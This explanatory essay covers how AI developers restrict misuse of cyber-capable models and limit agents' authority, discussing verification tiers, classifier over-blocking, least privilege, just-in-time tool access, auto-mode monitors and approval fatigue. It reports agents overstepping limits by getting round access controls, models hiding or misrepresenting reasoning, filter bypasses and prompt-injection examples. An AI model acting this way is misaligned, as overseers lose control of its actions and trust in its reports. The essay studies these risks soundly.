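In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell warn that limits on what a model will do tend to be blunt because they apply long before any harm occurs, when the developer knows little about the context. A question about how best to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the people who protect it. For this reason, society mostly deals with crime by limiting the damage and punishing offenders, though controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons are one exception. Anderljung and Hazell say early restrictions make most sense when the possible harm is severe,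 when later measures would not be enough, or when access can be restricted without affecting many honest users. Checking who the users are is one way to meet the last condition.

### Letting in the defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic initially shared Claude Mythos Preview with more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. The group was small enough for Anthropic to choose each member by hand. A criminal would have to get inside one of these organisations to use the model, but nearly everyone else with software to defend had to wait.

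OpenAI has tried to admit many more people. In February, it launched a programme for users who verify their identity, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Its example of an ambiguous request is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to the announcement, OpenAI doesn't think it's "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants to rely on objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and automate the checks over time.

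By August, the programme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the generally available GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive security requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. The same model completed 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

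For these requests, someone in the lower tier is treated almost like a stranger. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the remaining refusals therefore probably come from the model's own training. OpenAI recommends Blue for more routine work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and these figures don't measure how well it does that.

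Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access to the company's recent models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break in, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
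| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Unless it has a recognised accreditation or similar proof, a small testing firm that wants Red Team Access must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with qualifications in offensive security. It must also show a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. No tier allows extortion or the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic generally keeps records of what members do to watch for misuse.

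Approval of this kind is broader than the permissions Miller recommends for computer programs. It allows a type of work, whereas a security capability would specify the particular system the user may attack. Anthropic's rules, however, limit members to their own organisation's systems unless they get separate approval, and in-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test beforehand. This confirmation is only a promise, so Anthropic could also require proof that a tester controls a website before letting an agent attack it. That wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a shop's code from asking the model to study it, since the model has no way to check who owns the code.

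### How often filters stop the wrong people

Most users never apply to such a programme, so developers also need a way to sort requests from strangers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing's members, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with an extra set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, almost anything in biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's skills into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

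The filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Because of this margin, someone who finds a small gap in the filters is likely to get only harmless requests through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic reported at the launch that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the filters were right to stop, so it isn't the rate of wrongful blocking, and it averages over all users, many of whom never ask about biology or security. Silicon Canals reported that within a day of the launch, people complained that the weaker model had answered their routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. In a small informal test, seconds0 found that the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice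 questions on academic subjects, or 36%. Both figures can be right, because a programmer might go weeks without triggering a filter that a biology student triggers every day.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first so that it could release the model for other uses without delay. A new filter then reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly benefiting people with questions about health or schoolwork. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, although researchers in these fields may have the most to gain from the stronger one. Their work is also the hardest to distinguish from weapons research. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating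 parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

The security filter has also become more precise. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interruptions from the filter per session than with Fable 5. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find security flaws. It still doesn't let them use it to write exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do.

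Security researchers have complained about such filters since at least April. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had suddenly begun to block exploit work it had helped with days earlier. Once something in a conversation had set off the filter, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and the researcher had to start again. AppSec Santa (2026) describes how the filter blocked a writer who asked Claude Code about a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that targets Claude Code. Verification helps, but Anthropic warns approved members that the filters may still block work their tier allows.

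Users can at least complain about a block they can see. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 initially also had a hidden restriction on developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. A hidden filter is harder for attackers to study, which is why Anderljung and Hazell argue for keeping the details of detection secret. But an honest user who gets a poor answer because of a hidden filter may believe it.

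### Stopping help that anyone could get

The US government tried sorting users by identity three days after Fable 5's release, when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was responding to a finding by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had got past Fable 5's filter and led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American firms using Mythos 5 for defence. It began restoring access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

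Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in playing down its filter's failure, but this is the right comparison. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi, whose weights anyone can download, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents almost no harm. Anthropic still trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99% of the time, and says the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This looks like a poor trade by Anderljung and Hazell's measure, unless the same technique would also have led to more dangerous help.

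### Impostors and people left out

Proof of identity shows who a user is but not what the user wants. A verified employee of a respected firm can still sell an exploit, just as the dishonest employee could misuse the invoice agent. Criminals can also steal a member's account, so Anthropic requires members to use more than a password and to replace their account keys often. The company reports that people who copy its models' skills often use thousands of fake ordinary accounts. An attacker can also ask a series of harmless questions, perhaps from several accounts, and combine the answers into something harmful.

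Verification still makes misuse riskier, because a member whose name and records are on file has more to lose than an anonymous user. This restores some of the deterrence that restrains a human bookkeeper. Security researcher Helton's critical essay, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to banks' checks on their customers. Banks learn what a customer's normal activity looks like and examine anything unusual. This is harder to do with people who test security for a living, because their normal activity looks like an attack.

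Strict checks keep out honest people too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Independent researchers can get only Anthropic's lowest tier, however good they are, and the company at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high prices and changing rules make steady access to the strongest American models almost impossible for small and medium-sized firms. The experts it quotes say firms can defend themselves without those models, which makes exclusion less harmful, though still unfair.

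One remedy is to give small organisations the results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* proposes building the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. The verification programme's rules also let an approved firm use Claude to do security work for a customer, who receives a finished report but can't give the model instructions. A hospital could then learn about its own security flaws, but a criminal posing as a hospital couldn't use the model to attack somebody else. This is less useful to an independent researcher, who wants to try unusual ideas and so has to work with the model directly.

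### Using the delay

None of these controls work on a model whose weights are public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because users can run it privately and remove any filter that comes with it. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could remove the filter from early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

Toner, who works on AI policy, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting access can only delay misuse, because the cost of reaching any given level of skill falls quickly even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they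 would have to watch anyone with enough soil, since soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to permanently control access to a fixed level of hacking skill would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner calls the period between a skill's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could repair software with the new models, train the staff of power and water companies, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of this needs no AI. Toner supports keeping the strongest models private for a while to lengthen the buffer, and improving forecasts of dangerous skills so that defenders can start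 earlier.

On this view, a verification programme succeeds if it keeps the skill from attackers until defenders are ready, even if some impostors eventually get through. But this delay may be short. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months. Four months later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the hacking skill it showed in tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it in September with stronger restrictions. According to OpenAI, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. One cautious company therefore can't set the length of the delay, although Astra's weights are private, so its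 release doesn't mean that criminals can use the skill freely.

Toner admits that the strategy could fail if progress is very fast or if infrastructure is too hard to repair in time. A new technique could also turn models that are already public into much better hackers, leaving no buffer. Toner doesn't expect adaptation to work against an AI that seizes power for itself.

The argument gives companies a practical reason, apart from fairness, to give more defenders access. If Mythos finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's developers can write a fix within days, but every hospital and shop that uses it still has to install the fix. Flaws in software that only one hospital uses may go unnoticed until somebody with a strong model looks for them. An organisation that gets access only once similar models are public has no head start on its attackers.

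## Does restriction get harder as the work becomes more open-ended?

Even when a firm knows who is using an agent, it must still decide what the agent should be able to access. That is easy when someone can list the steps of a job beforehand, as with paying an approved bill. It is harder when the work is open-ended, meaning that nobody can list its steps, tools or stopping point before it starts. For example, the firm might ask its invoice agent to find out why suppliers are so often paid late, and to fix the problem. The cause might be a misfiled contract, a manager who approves bills only on Fridays, or a wrong setting in the accounting software.

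### Agents take on whole projects

Agents have quickly become better at such work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When researchers released it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model at a high-effort setting, and between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other models. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, and the best agent still fails more than half the projects.

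People are also delegating more work to agents. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the share of projects showing activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

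The index is evidence of agents' skill, but much weaker evidence of how much authority they need. In a freelance project, the agent receives a brief and some files and returns finished work. It can choose its own methods, but it doesn't need the client's bank login. The late-payments job is also open-ended, but it is harder to restrict because the agent may have to read the firm's email and change its settings. A high score therefore doesn't prove that open-ended work requires broad access, though it does mean that more firms will have an agent good enough that they consider granting it.

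### A policy with no author

Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what a program needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why this is difficult with agents. The developer of an Android app builds it for a fixed set of tasks and chooses the permissions for them. The user sees the list when installing the app, and an expert can inspect the code to check whether the app needs each one. But an agent's model in effect makes up a new program for each request. There is no finished code to inspect and no developer who knew what the job would be, so the user's request is the only guide to which permissions the agent needs.

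In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. A good policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but block access to everything else in the user's account. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent needs to read the page but no longer needs to write on it. The system could wipe the agent's memory and create a new policy from the new request. That is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the system keeps the memory, it has to revise the policy while the agent's input contains text that strangers wrote.

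A task can also grow as the agent reads. Issue 745 may depend on another issue, and a helpful agent would read both before summarising. Its task would then change because of something it read, which is also how prompt injection works. Christodorescu and colleagues say the two cases differ in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads code from another site, so they track each script's source and limit what the script can reach. Current agents mostly lack reliable ways to do both. CaMeL does track sources, but only while it runs a program that the agent wrote beforehand.

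Even a well-chosen policy is hard to enforce if the agent's actions don't show what their effects will be. An agent that operates a website through the screen only clicks and types, and a rule about clicks can't allow posting a comment while blocking the deletion of a project. A system called ceLLMate applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, which show what a click will do. The website's developers must supply information about those messages, and someone still has to choose the rules.

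### Three tools or forty

Suppose the firm has 40 tools that it could connect to its agent. Paying an approved bill always takes the same 3, so the firm grants only those. The late-payments job will use 8, but nobody knows in advance which of the 40 they will be. If the firm grants all 40, anyone who hijacks the agent can use them all, including the 32 that the job doesn't need.

The firm could instead grant authority as the agent asks for it. If the agent uses each of the 8 tools 25 times and something checks every use, the job takes 200 decisions. If each decision has a chance e of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n decisions is

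1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 1%, the three ways of granting authority compare as follows.

| How the firm grants authority | Decisions during the job | Unused tools left open | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tools at the start | 0 | 32 | 0% |
| Each tool when the agent first needs it | 8 | 0 | 8% |
| Each use of each tool | 200 | 0 | 87% |

The middle option looks best in the table, but once the firm has granted the payment tool, the agent can pay anyone with it for the rest of the job. Checking each use removes that freedom but requires many more decisions. To keep the chance of any mistake in 200 decisions below 10%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 1,900.

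The 87% overstates the danger in one respect. Some mistakes are wrongful refusals, which waste time but do no damage, and most requests in an honest job are harmless. If only 4 of the 200 were dangerous and the check missed 1% of dangerous requests, the chance of letting one through would be about 4%. The assumption that mistakes are independent is more worrying. A check that misclassifies one request will probably misclassify all requests of the same kind, and an attacker can look for that kind. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about guards built on language models, noting that a guard that refuses correctly 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to find and exploit.

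### Opening each tool when its turn comes

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding risky tools from an agent until the job has reached the point where it needs them. Each tool comes with a description of what must be true before the agent uses it, what will be true afterwards, how risky it is and what must confirm it. Software then searches for a route from the present situation to the goal and picks the one with the lowest score:

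score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool, such as one that reads a file, adds 0 to the total risk. A tool whose effects the user can reverse, such as one that moves a file, adds 1, and one that sends, deletes or pays adds 4. The owner sets λ according to how much risk matters. With λ at 2, a single deletion scores 9 and three harmless steps score 3, so the software takes the longer route.

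At each step, the agent sees only the tools it needs next. If a user asks it to answer Dana's email about the budget, it can read the email and draft a reply, but the tool for sending stays hidden until a trusted check has confirmed the recipient. Dana's email might contain a planted instruction to forward the conversation to a stranger. The agent has no tool for forwarding when it reads the email, so the instruction fails even if the model tries to follow it.

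Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and an artificial agent that obeys every planted instruction it can. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all the tools, but none succeeded with their method, and the agent still completed every task. A version that looked for the shortest route regardless of risk let 25% of attacks through. In tests with seven real language models, 25% of attacks again succeeded with the shortest-route version and none with their method.

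The method depends on where the confirmation comes from. When the researchers let planted text forge it, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. The same could happen if the invoice agent accepted an email as confirmation of new bank details. The method also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once it is open, so an agent with permission to pay could still pay the wrong amount. The results also depend on λ. At 0.5, the system failed half the tasks that required a risky tool.

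These tests provide little evidence about open-ended work, because the researchers had already done the difficult work of defining the problem. They wrote the tasks, the attacks and the tools' descriptions, and each task had a precise goal, such as a sent email. No listed tool produces an open-ended result like "suppliers get their money on time", so the software couldn't search for a way to reach it. Labelling the tools also took judgement, and the two people who did it disagreed about some of them, for example whether changing a calendar entry is a serious risk when the entry might be a legal deadline. Just-in-time authority is a good way to carry out a policy, but someone still has to decide what the policy should be.

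### Letting a model decide

A language model could write a policy for every request, which no human has time to do. Christodorescu and colleagues list this as an open research problem. The user's request alone doesn't show that issue 745 depends on another issue. A model that also reads what the agent has found can write a better-fitting policy, but an attacker's text may then influence it. The researchers suggest expressing policies in a language precise enough for software to work out how each new rule changes the agent's total authority. In the late-payments job, such software might detect that the agent can now both edit suppliers' details and pay them, though each permission had looked reasonable by itself.

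Anthropic uses a less ambitious method in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a separate model judges each risky action just before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so neither can persuade it to allow an action. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. At that rate, the check would miss at least one action in about half of jobs with four such actions.

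In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change might or might not want it to overwrite the record of earlier versions. A model that writes policies in advance would have to interpret the same vague request with less information about what the agent was going to do. Better models should interpret such requests more accurately, but sometimes the user hasn't yet decided what to allow.

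### What people approve

Users know better than any model what they meant, so the obvious remedy is to ask them. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

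In a better test of whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were the same throughout the session. The decline matters for open-ended jobs, which need the most decisions and would therefore tire people most.

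People review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about how to do the job rather than safety. Still, asking a person to approve a few substantial steps seems a better use of their attention than asking 200 separate questions. But a plan for an open-ended job is less informative, because the agent will revise it as it learns more.

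Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that in effect lets the agent run anything. More experienced users do this more often. In Anthropic's earlier data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions.

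Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still supervise the agent, but do it by watching and stepping in. That can work well for programming, where users can usually restore an earlier version, but it is less useful when the agent has just sent a customer an email that can't be undone. Only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million from other companies' agents looked irreversible, but a long job contains many actions, and a single irreversible one may be enough to cause harm.

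In the same sample, people supervised agents less on harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

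The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than treating it as an inevitable result of greater skill. A developer can indeed make a very skilled agent stop and ask. But about half of Claude Code's command-line users had found a way to make it ask less often, so the developer's choice has limited effect unless the restriction barely inconveniences users.

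### A workspace that nobody needs back

A disposable sandbox avoids most of these decisions. It is a temporary computer, cut off from the user's own, that the system deletes when the session ends. The agent can use any tool inside it because nothing there is worth protecting. Claude works this way when it runs code in Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that little can go wrong in such a sandbox, but that the agent can do little there because it has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files. Developers can add abilities to the sandbox, but Anthropic describes this as high-maintenance work. Someone has to configure each new ability, and any that needs the network or the user's machine breaks the isolation.

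How much a sandbox limits an agent's usefulness depends on which part of the work is open-ended. Someone who wants a short animation can put the brief and the source files into a sandbox and let the agent work however it likes. The agent's steps are unpredictable, but only the finished video leaves the sandbox, and the client can watch it. Many freelance projects have this form, so a sandbox may not hinder them much.

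Part of the late-payments job fits too. The firm can copy a year of bills and settings into a sandbox with no internet connection. The agent can then test different approval rules on the old bills without paying anybody, and propose a change to the accounting software. The firm only has to restrict how the proposal leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar arrangement for programmers, in which a gateway checks that the agent sends code only to one chosen branch, a separate copy of the project's code. Someone can then review the change before adding it to the main version.

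Letting an agent investigate freely, then having a reviewer check its result before it is used, is the most promising approach to open-ended work, but the job must be able to wait for the reviewer, and the reviewer must be able to judge the result. The online shop's broken checkout doesn't fit, because the cause may appear only under real traffic and the shop loses orders every minute. Work that consists mostly of dealing with other people, such as negotiating with a supplier over several weeks, doesn't fit either.

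Employers also get used to granting more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it makes its developers more productive.

### Agents that reach for more

A firm that grants all 40 tools might hope the agent will avoid the dangerous ones when it doesn't need them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent has six tools that can all do the job, three with narrow authority and three with more than the job requires. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that can search the user's whole workspace, including email and files.

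Six of the eleven models chose a broader tool than necessary in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so most often, in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The researchers made the narrow tools fail at first with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in another 13, and after trying two in another 35.

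A busy user might want some of this. A person whose calendar tool had failed twice might also open the full workspace instead of trying a third time. But the test shows why unused authority matters even without an attacker. More goes wrong in long jobs than in short ones, and each failure gives the agent a reason to use a more powerful tool. The tests end after five turns, so they don't measure what happens over several hours.

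Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from choosing unnecessary authority. Yang and colleagues gave two models this training, and both did much less harm on AgentHarm. But one still chose unnecessary authority in 62.5% of scenarios, down from 68.8%, and the other's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at this habit worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with hardly any loss on general tests. Developers can therefore train a preference for narrow tools, but they have to target it specifically.

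OpenAI's disclosures suggest that more advanced agents sometimes go past their limits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases that the company had published by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In some, agents got round access controls or used resources they had not been given in order to finish a task. In two cases, the model's written reasoning included questions about whether the action was permitted or ethical, and the model then went ahead.

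Nineteen cases can't show how often this happens, since Forlini doesn't report how many tasks the agents did without trouble. The delay in finding them matters more, because a person can't stop an action that nobody has noticed. A possible cause in one case was that an automated grader didn't consistently mark the agent's behaviour as wrong. Training that rewards a result however the agent reached it will encourage such behaviour. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and monitoring, and has cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. Cutting them off simply reduces the models' authority. That is practical in a laboratory that can simulate the internet, but not for a customer who wants an agent to deal with real websites.

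*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports broader doubts among staff at the leading companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that the models have been hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it, which would weaken any check that relies on reading it.

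These reports give the opinions of unnamed people and include no results that an outsider could examine. But the people closest to the models have the best view of them, and many have a financial interest in seeing them released. One option they are debating is to keep future models inside the companies. That limits who can misuse a model, but the companies' own developers are among the people who give agents the most authority. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

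### Do stronger models need less room?

However, in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, stronger models tended to lose less usefulness when they had to commit to a plan in advance. A better planner might be able to name 12 of the firm's 40 tools that include the 8 it will need. The firm would then leave only 4 unused tools open, whereas a weaker planner would need all 40 to be open.

Stronger models are also harder to hijack. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, all 720 attacks on each of three recent Claude models in auto mode failed. Even without permission checks, the average success rate was 0.09%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so attacks written for the new ones might do better. If hijacking becomes rare, leaving an agent with some extra tools will be less dangerous, unless the user is dishonest.

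Planning well within a limit takes much the same skill as finding a way around it. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often past restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Sound limits can therefore reduce a stronger model's usefulness less, but a gap in those limits can let it do more damage. As models improve, software that blocks an action regardless of the model's reasons becomes more valuable than before, while a list of forbidden actions becomes less valuable.

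The two sides have also studied different kinds of work. The encouraging results on planning come from short tasks with known tools, in areas such as office work and industrial maintenance. The study of 720 attacks covers hijacking in somewhat more varied tasks but doesn't measure lost usefulness. The discouraging reports come mainly from inside the companies and involve very strong models working on research and other hard problems in training and tests. ToolPrivBench covers ordinary fields such as databases and healthcare, but its scenarios last at most five turns and the models it tested are no longer the strongest.

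None of these studies measured how much worse a current model performs under restriction in a job that takes days and changes direction. Researchers could start with the Remote Labor Index, which already has the projects and a standard for judging the results. They could run the same model with all its tools, with tools granted on demand, and in a closed sandbox, then compare the scores. The sandboxed model would probably do well, since the end product of most of those projects is a file. A fairer test of jobs like the late payments would need a simulated firm with working email, a bank account and suppliers who reply.
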